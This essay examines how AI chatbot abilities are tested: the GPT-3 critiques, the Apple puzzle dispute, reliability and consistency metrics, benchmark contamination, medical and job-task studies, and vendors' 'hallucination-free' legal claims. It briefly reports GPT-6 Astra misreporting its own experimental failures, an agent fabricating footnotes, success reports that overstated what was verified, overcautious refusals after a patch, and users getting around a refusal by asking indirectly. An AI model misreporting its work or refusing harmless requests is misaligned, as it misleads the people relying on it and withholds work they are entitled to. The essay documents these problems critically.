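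The GPT-3 stories had a demand of this kind, because GPT-3 continued text and the text didn't show whether it came from a safety leaflet or a murder mystery. When a novelist mentions that a character can't smell a drink, the drink is usually poisoned. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, got around this by retrying questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, the previous model, after an introduction saying that the physicist Stephen Hawking would answer them clearly and correctly. Asked how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each, GPT-3 wrote, "Two, of course." It answered the other questions well too. The introduction didn't contain the answers, so GPT-3 must have got them from its training in some form, whether or not that counts as understanding.

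Almost any failure could be blamed on the prompt, so a critic can fairly ask anyone who makes this defence for a prompt that works. If capable testers try many reasonable wordings and examples and the model still fails, inability becomes the better explanation. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot should count a failure caused by poor wording as much as any other failure, because customers word things badly.

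### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a larger version of the same dispute. The researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used puzzles because the difficulty could increase gradually and a program could check every move. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

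| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a line | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Row actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
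| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | By 30 blocks |

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and accuracy fell to almost nothing for both on the hardest. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had plenty of room left. In a separate test, the researchers put a method for solving Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

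Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the test mistook a failure to write out the full solution for a failure to reason. A Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens, or word fragments, per move, and the models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which is enough for 12 disks but not 13. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models chose to stop, pointing to one that wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

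Stopping early may explain some failures, but probably not most of them. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. If a model had only stopped early, the moves it did list would have been correct.

Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. Apple had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which makes the puzzle unsolvable, and had given the models zero for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and pointed out that the collapse began at three pairs, where a solution exists. They also dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

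Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a maths teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand isn't looking for the answer that software would give. Both sides have a point, because writing a method and carrying it out are different abilities. The program is also a standard exercise that the models had surely seen in training, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. But if a programmer wrote it and then made a mistake at move 45 by hand, the mistake wouldn't show that they didn't understand the puzzle.

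Small slips could produce the whole Hanoi collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the attempt, its chance of solving $n$ disks is

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

If a model has the same probability $p$ = 0.99 of getting each move right, its chance of getting every move right is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and practically zero for ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, as it would if small random errors were accumulating.

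Shojaee and colleagues had argued against a related explanation, that the random choice of tokens caused the failures, by showing that R1 still collapsed at eight disks with its temperature set to zero. But this removes only the randomness in picking each token, and a model can make mistakes without it. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. This is harder to explain, because its error rate per move can't have been the same for both.

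Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, and Gemini still failed at around eight disks. They take this as a sign of limited reasoning. The result does count against the output limit as the explanation, but small errors would still add up over the 255 moves that eight disks require, however many messages they were spread across. Two copies of Gemini working together struggled from four disks, mostly making legal moves back and forth without progress, which looks more like bad planning than an occasional slip.

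The small river puzzles are better evidence against the 2025 models than Hanoi is. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) counts at most 128 arrangements of three pairs and a boat, many of which break the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong as early as the fourth of the 11 crossings, which would rarely happen if it made mistakes on only 1% of moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such puzzles in training. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-seat boat version that Claude failed, so not all reasoning models of 2025 shared the failure.

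In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus welcomed the Apple paper but acknowledged a weakness in its argument, which is that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answered that people invented computers to do such tedious work without error. That is a fair complaint about a product, but it shifts the question from whether the machine reasons to whether it is reliable. If ordinary people fail the test and can still reason, failing it can't show that a machine doesn't reason.

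Later work has focused on where the errors come from and how to correct them. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for Hanoi and Checker Jumping and has them write down the position after every move, so that researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a badly recorded position. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system assigns each move to separate model calls, which vote on it. The paper reports that single models usually managed only five or six disks. The success therefore belongs to the whole system, but it depended on the model usually getting each move right.

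The Apple results are evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures on their own, but not that there is a general barrier to reasoning. Seventeen months after the paper appeared, Alpöge and Claude had the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. The proof took months of expert-guided work, so it can't be used to judge how many disks Claude could manage unaided. But whatever stopped the 2025 models at eight disks did not prevent later models from doing far harder reasoning.

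### Successes that prove too little

A correct answer can mislead in the same way as a wrong one. In the tax example, a correct answer to a clear question makes it 95% likely that the assistant can apply the rule, assuming that an assistant without the ability would be right only 5% of the time. But if the worked answer is in its training data, an assistant that can't apply the rule might still be right 80% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability that the assistant can apply the rule from 50% to only 54%.

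In the list of GPT-3 trials, at the setting that always picked the most probable text, the drinker ended up in hospital when bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant was added to the cranberry juice. Marcus and Davis graded all three answers as successes. When grape juice was added, the drinker died. GPT-3 could have produced all four endings by applying the rule that anyone who drinks something without smelling it comes to harm, so the answers give little reason to think that it could recognise bleach as dangerous. The later success with grape juice is also weak evidence, because GPT-3 had only two options and would have been right half the time by chance. Asking the two-option question again with bleach would have been a better test.

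Shojaee and colleagues found signs that some of the models' success in mathematics comes from memorisation. The models they tested did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME, a US school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the 2025 one. The 2024 questions had been public for longer, so the models may have been trained on them. This evidence is only suggestive, since the two editions could differ in ways that affect people and models differently.

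Some impressive successes are also easier than they sound. In tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across the river in a four-seat boat, the size needed for that many pairs. With four seats, one pair can row back and forth and take the others across one pair at a time, which solves the puzzle in 197 crossings with no further planning. The researchers see this result as evidence of strong reasoning, but five pairs in a three-seat boat were much harder for Gemini.

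Demonstrations by critics and companies alike are also selective. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) describes his results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says that he left out about ten correct answers to one story. A company that shows ten good answers on stage rarely says how many it tried. In 2022, the phrase "Let's think step by step" became popular because adding it to a question raised GPT-3's scores on a couple of well-known benchmarks. Marcus recounts in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that Davis defeated it on his first attempt by asking when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3's response included a few hours to bury the cow and nine months for a new one to be born, and gave nine months as the answer. The benchmark gains were real but limited to certain kinds of problem.

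### Patch or improvement?

When a chatbot starts to get a famous question right, its makers may have improved it generally, or only fixed that question. Fresh variants can separate the two. A tester changes the names, numbers and setting but keeps the problem the same, and also writes some versions in which the correct answer is different, such as bleach for grape juice. Suppose the results look like this:

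| Questions | Old version | New version, if patched | New version, if generally improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famous question, asked 20 times | 2 right | 20 right | 18 right |
| 20 fresh variants | 6 right | 7 right | 17 right |
| 20 related questions that usually went well | 17 right | 14 right | 18 right |

The last row is there because a patch can cause problems elsewhere. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users got it to judge whether someone was a good scientist based on race and gender. OpenAI quickly arranged for a largely canned refusal. This was a fine answer to the original question, but it behaved as a narrow fix does. According to Marcus and Davis, people got around it by asking indirectly, while ChatGPT became absurdly cautious about some harmless questions.

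Without testing variants of a question, it can be very hard to tell whether somebody has patched a chatbot's answer by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier invented various explanations, including one about the prices of corn and krill, but now it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The identical answers could mean that somebody had written the reply by hand. But Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, found that the newer version's answers varied much less in general, so repetition alone is poor evidence of a patch. They and the blogger Scott Alexander had separately given it the same story about a lawyer's bathing suit, and the first 15 words of the two replies were almost the same.

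Alexander had retried six of the prompts that GPT-3 failed in 2020. It got four right, one wrong and one doubtful. Davis and Marcus objected that someone who retests only failures can find improvement but never decline, and they reran the whole set of about 80 prompts in June 2022. GPT-3 succeeded on 50%, up from 45%. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the rise is 5 points, give or take 13, so it may be due to chance. Some answers had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly said that six frogs, minus two, plus three makes seven, but in 2022 it said five. Davis and Marcus also noticed that the bizarre tangents had mostly gone, though their strict grading hardly reflected this improvement.

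The next version, GPT-4, showed a much clearer change. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, reports that it correctly answered all 15 of the old prompts its author tried. Readers replied that OpenAI might have trained it on those questions. Marcus had raised the same suspicion a year earlier, and outsiders couldn't check because the company kept its training data secret. One commenter pointed out that articles about the failures mostly reproduced GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on them wouldn't obviously teach a model the right ones. GPT-4 also did just as well on two prompts that the post's author had reworded, which is a small sample but suggests a general improvement. Researchers can also build new tests from past failures. Google's Humanity's First Exam (2026) draws its easy questions from ones that some model had already got wrong.

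### How old failures expire

GPT-3 failed the grape juice story in 2020, and anyone who cites its answer, "You are now dead," today is describing that 2020 model. In 2022, Alexander got a correct answer, while Davis and Marcus got one they graded as flawed, which said that the drink wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine. GPT-4 passed in 2023.

In *My Bet*, Alexander predicted that larger models would fix the silly mistakes that critics found, as they had before. Marcus agreed that larger models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he maintained that the underlying problem, their lack of a model of the world, remained. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because, as he explained in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he expected them to succeed.

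The bet could not have settled the matter, because both sides predicted the same result. Any imperfect system will fail somewhere if clever people search for a day. A better bet would have named a type of question in advance, such as physical reasoning, and a score on new examples that would count as success. Critics can fairly answer the charge that they keep changing their standards. If somebody claims that a model has general intelligence, each important ability it lacks counts against the claim, even if the critic thought of it only recently. But critics can't treat each new gap as proof that models will never fill it.

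Anyone who claims a chatbot can't do something also needs to test the current version. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a February 2025 forum post, accused Marcus of calling tasks impossible that newer reasoning models could already do. Failures are now fixed quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, each of which at least two people have solved without special training. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why two leading 2026 models did badly on it. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a confident but wrong theory of the game. GPT-5.5 came up with better ideas but didn't act on them. In one environment, it identified a mirror effect but went on comparing the game to Tetris and Frogger.

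Later in the year, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 had raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%. It solved five environments that no model had solved before, and worked out equations for reflections on its own. ARC Prize attributed the improvement to better reasoning. A critic who had concluded from the earlier failures that language models couldn't do such tasks would have been wrong within months, though a score of 30.2% still leaves many failures to study.

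Probably the most famous failure on an easy question is counting the letter r in "strawberry". In 2024, chatbots often said there were two. A model receives the word as tokens, not as ten letters, so the question tests whether it knows how each token is spelled as well as whether it can count. Commenters on the GPT-4 post had discussed similar mistakes the year before. GPT-4 could name the third digit of the third three-digit prime number, but it got the third word of a sentence wrong. Tokens explain that mistake less convincingly, as one commenter noted, because spaces separate the words.

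Reasoning models, which OpenAI began to release in September 2024, can spell out "strawberry" letter by letter and count the r's as they go, and they usually get the answer right. The correct answer is also now widely available online, so a chatbot that says "three" may only be repeating it. A made-up word is a better test of whether a chatbot can count letters.

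## Why do chatbots that score well on tests fail in use?

A chatbot can show a real ability on a fair test and still fail the people who rely on it. A typical test presents each question once, with all the necessary facts and a known right answer. In everyday use, people reword their questions, leave out details and ask for work that no answer key covers. Some scores are also too high, because the questions were in the model's training data or because the test measures something other than what its name suggests.

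### One success is not consistency

If a chatbot succeeds on each try with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row is

$$P(k \text{ successes}) = p^k$$

A chatbot that succeeds at 95% of tasks has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at ten in a row. An office that gives it ten tasks a day should expect at least one mistake on about two days out of five.

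The formula suits ten different tasks better than one task repeated ten times. Suppose a chatbot always gets the same 95 out of 100 questions right and the other five wrong. The chance of ten right answers is 95% if someone picks one question at random and asks it ten times, but about 58% if they pick ten different questions at random.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of consistency. The Google team wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

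From the six answers, the researchers estimated the chance that four tries at a question would all succeed. If $c$ of the six answers are right, that chance is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A model with five right answers out of six gets only one-third, because just five of the 15 possible sets of four answers avoid the mistake. The strictest measure multiplies this figure across the four questions in a family, so it is the chance of getting 16 answers right out of 16. These are the results for the five most consistent models and two others, published in November 2026:

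| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Whole family, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 97% on single tries and 86% on whole families. If all 16 tries in a family had been independent, the family average would have been about 60%. The actual figure is higher because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. Asking the same question four times lowered the top five's average by only about 1.3 points, and most of the drop came from adding the three variants.

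The four questions in each family look almost interchangeable, but a model's failure on one only weakly predicted failure on the others. Among the 12 most consistent models, most families with any mistakes had them on just one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused few problems. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot on one example therefore can't be sure that it will handle the next one, even if the two look alike.

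Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group had got it wrong, so the exam is full of questions that models find difficult, and the 86% is not an estimate for easy questions in general. The questions are not trivial for people either. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper, and the researchers discarded any that fewer than three of them solved. Even on the remaining questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try.

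Different questions are hard for people and models. Among all the candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found among the easiest. This is an example of jagged performance, in which a model succeeds at tasks people find hard but fails at tasks they find easy. Users have trouble anticipating these failures because they naturally judge a question's difficulty by how hard it would be for them. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in seeing, such as miscounting partly hidden objects.

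### How to measure reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They propose twelve measures of what an average score leaves out, grouped under four headings. The headings come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators want to know how a system fails as well as how often.

| Heading | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
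|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the actions taken and the cost | Low for all models. Agents chose similar actions each time but in a different order |
| Robustness (3) | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most agents coped with broken tools and new formats, but many did worse after a rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but was not always better at picking out the failures |
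| Safety (2) | Had a model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The main measure of consistency gives each task a score and averages the scores. If the agent succeeds at a task in a share $p$ of its runs, the task's score is

$$1 - 4p(1 - p)$$

A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1. A task it completes in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one it completes half the time scores 0. An agent that always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest therefore scores 1, while one with an even chance on every task scores close to 0, although both are 50% accurate.

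A task that the agent always fails also scores 1 for consistency. This is deliberate, because an owner can plan around a predictable failure. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. That may be right, but a weak model can also score high for consistency by failing the same tasks every time, so a buyer would need to see accuracy as well.

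The results on confidence matter most to anyone deciding which answers to check. If an agent reports 70% confidence after every task and succeeds at 70% of them, its confidence is correct on average but useless for choosing which work to review. On the customer-service tasks, newer agents were generally better than older ones at reporting lower confidence when they failed. On the general-assistant tasks, they were not noticeably better, and some of the latest models were worse.

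The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the remaining 1%. They acknowledge that other researchers might reasonably choose different measures or weights. They also used only one set of supporting software for each group of tasks, and a different set might have produced different results.

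### What gets lost between the user and the chatbot

Both of those studies gave the models complete instructions, but real users have to work out what to say. Bean, Payne and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026). They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

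When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, users often left out details that a doctor would have asked about. The models also sometimes misread what users said, and two people who described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain got opposite advice. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, it often listed others too, and many users didn't pick the right one.

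Losses at each step of a conversation multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that users pass on the deciding details 70% of the time, the chatbot then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users adopt its suggestion 60% of the time. Users would then reach the right answer in 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 40%, of cases. If the chatbot named the right condition every time it had the details, that figure would rise by only about two percentage points. Asking better questions or making clearer recommendations could raise it far more.

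The participants imagined an illness from a written description, and people with real symptoms might mention different things. All three models also date from 2024, so we can't infer from the percentages how people would do with the chatbots of late 2026. Newer models may well ask for missing details more often, but a test that gives the model the whole case at once can't show whether they do. Bean and colleagues also found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the results with real people. Companies that test their products on simulated customers, as Maiorano did, may likewise get results that don't predict how the products will work with real ones.

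### Benchmarks are tidier than work

People who run benchmarks want to grade many answers quickly and consistently, which favours tasks with clear instructions and a definite end. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this to searching under a streetlight. Its main example is GDPval, a set of job tasks from across the US economy that OpenAI built with the help of hundreds of experts. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry professionals on GDPval, but AI's effect on the economy remained small.

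Anson Ho, a researcher, tried to get AI to do three pieces of his own work. He chose tasks he expected to be difficult and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first, but after two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied an article's text into a publishing site but then made up the footnotes.

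The last task was probably the easiest for a person. It was hard for the agent partly because the agent had to find its way around a screen. METR, a group that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Epoch AI, these estimates were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for METR's main set. At 100 times shorter, an estimate of five hours becomes three minutes. An estimate from one kind of task can therefore be badly wrong for another.

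Even benchmarks built from paid work leave out much of what a job involves. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two other benchmarks. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but argue that even very high scores would not mean AI could do the whole job, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

Scores also differ greatly between these benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete entire freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded at 6.3% of the projects, although an earlier model had matched professionals on GDPval. Claude Fable 5 succeeded at 16.1%, up from a best score of 2.5% when the test began in October 2025.

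Epoch AI turned Ho's experiment into a regular test on the kinds of work it does, including graphic design and planning research. Its staff grade the results by hand, to the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

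A score of 65% can overstate how much of the work is done. Hong and colleagues say that they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The requirements that models met may also have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who received that report would have had to find the mistake, redo the experiment and rewrite the conclusions, which might take longer than doing the work from scratch.

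Newer models did better in November, but none of the six tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor's work analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

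These tests have their own weakness, because Epoch's staff both set the standard and do the jobs being tested. The choice of tasks also keeps the results looking bad. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, models can keep failing every task in it while doing more of the actual job.

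### When the test measures something else

A model can also score well because its training text included the test's questions and answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a random fifth of a benchmark's questions and can solve 60% of the rest. It scores 68% on the benchmark, but would get only 60% of similar questions right in use, where the memorised answers don't help.

Outsiders usually can't check for leaks directly, but keeping questions secret helps. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept 432 private, so if a future model does much better on the public ones, memorisation will be a likely explanation. An agent with web access can also look up the answers during the test, which is one reason Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks. Developers can still train a model on many similar questions, so new ones don't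 completely solve the problem. Hong and colleagues compare this to a student whose school teaches to the test.

Memorisation can cause wrong answers too. In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed the detail that answer depended on.

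Even a test with no leaked questions may not measure the ability it is named for. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about pictures, points out that scores on visual tests also reflect language skills and general knowledge, and that models can partly answer some questions without the picture. For example, a model can guess that a banana is yellow without seeing the photograph. One way to detect this problem is to run the test again without the pictures, since a score that hardly changes shows that the test was not measuring sight.

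In business software, a check that is easy to automate often stands in for a test of whether the software works. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built by engineers at the software company EPAM Systems, that uses language models to convert code from Oracle databases to PostgreSQL, another kind of database. The converted code may install without error messages and still behave differently from the original. When the engineers compared 216 pieces with a real Oracle database, they could demonstrate that 108 were correct. The other half were not necessarily wrong, but the system's reports of success had overstated what anyone could confirm.

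Before trusting a score, Grynets and colleagues also check what score an agent that does no useful work would get. If such an agent scores well, something is wrong with the grading.

### When a benchmark understates a system

Tests can also make a system look worse than it is, most directly when the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a simulation in which agents help airline customers change bookings or get refunds. An earlier team had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and unclear instructions. On the other 26 tasks, accuracy was significantly higher. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

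It is easy to write faulty test questions, even when trying to keep them simple. After the human trials, Kelly and colleagues still had 251 families of questions that most people could answer. After a further check, they threw out 115 of these (46%) for faults such as ambiguous pictures, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task. Without that check, some of the researchers' mistakes would have been counted as models failing easy questions.

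Results can also depend heavily on how much reasoning a model does before it answers, which many models let the user choose. On whole families of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 8.0% with almost no reasoning to 44.7%. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. A tester who used the low setting would have greatly underestimated these models. But the published ranking uses each model's highest available setting, so a customer whose product runs the same model at low effort may get much worse results than the ranking suggests.

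A poorly chosen prompt can hide an ability, but no prompt is best everywhere. Grynets and colleagues changed the instructions for a chatbot that sorts requests by what the user wants. The change raised its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points in one installation, lowered it by 3.4 points in a second and made no difference in a third. A company that copied the best prompt from someone else's test could make its own chatbot worse.

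Missing tools have a similar effect. *Humanity's First Exam* does not let models run programs, so a model that would normally use code to count the words in a sentence has to count them unaided. This is a fair test of the model by itself, and the human volunteers also had no calculators or word counters, but it is less useful to someone choosing a product that comes with those tools. Similarly, Ho says of his own experiment that more skilled users might have got better work out of the same agents in the same hour.

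## What happens when advertised accuracy is checked?

Most buyers read advertisements rather than benchmarks or audits, and the seller chooses both the advertised figure and the conditions behind it. Some advertised claims are false under any interpretation. Others are true under narrow conditions, but readers assume they apply much more broadly. A good test can expose a false claim, but a narrowly true one may pass every test and still mislead people.

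### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both began selling chatbots to lawyers in late 2023, a few months after a New York lawyer got into trouble for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said the company's method, retrieval-augmented generation, "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In this method, software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so the model doesn't have to rely only on its training.

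Neither company had published evidence for these claims when Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested them in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). The Stanford and Yale team prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that nobody could accuse it of picking questions the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as those about precedents that a court had since overturned. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken idea about the law. The researchers pasted every question into the legal products by hand, partly because LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries.

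An answer counted as a hallucination if it said anything false or cited a source that did not support its claims. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations. To test the grading rules, a fourth person who had seen only the written instructions regraded 48 of the answers. The new grades matched the originals 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers and is calculated from the rounded figures in the others.

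| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a database, so retrieval probably helped. But with 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 17% is about 12% to 22%, well above zero. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% only because it so often gave no usable answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced.

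The Westlaw figures come from a second round of testing. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the researchers first published results for Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of guidance by the company's own lawyers. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and in late May 2024 the researchers put the same questions to AI-Assisted Research. It was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong.

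LexisNexis released a new version after the test and explained that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This means that each link leads to a real document, but the answer can still be wrong. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. They point out that a product that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet this standard. They also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases "decided" in 2025, so even the narrow claim may have been false.

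Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose, so a vendor could fairly object that they were harder than the ones lawyers usually ask. The researchers don't present 17% or 33% as the rate a typical lawyer would see, and only the companies know what their customers ask. The study is strong evidence against the advertisements' implied claim that retrieval had solved the problem, but it doesn't measure how often the problem came up in ordinary work at law firms.

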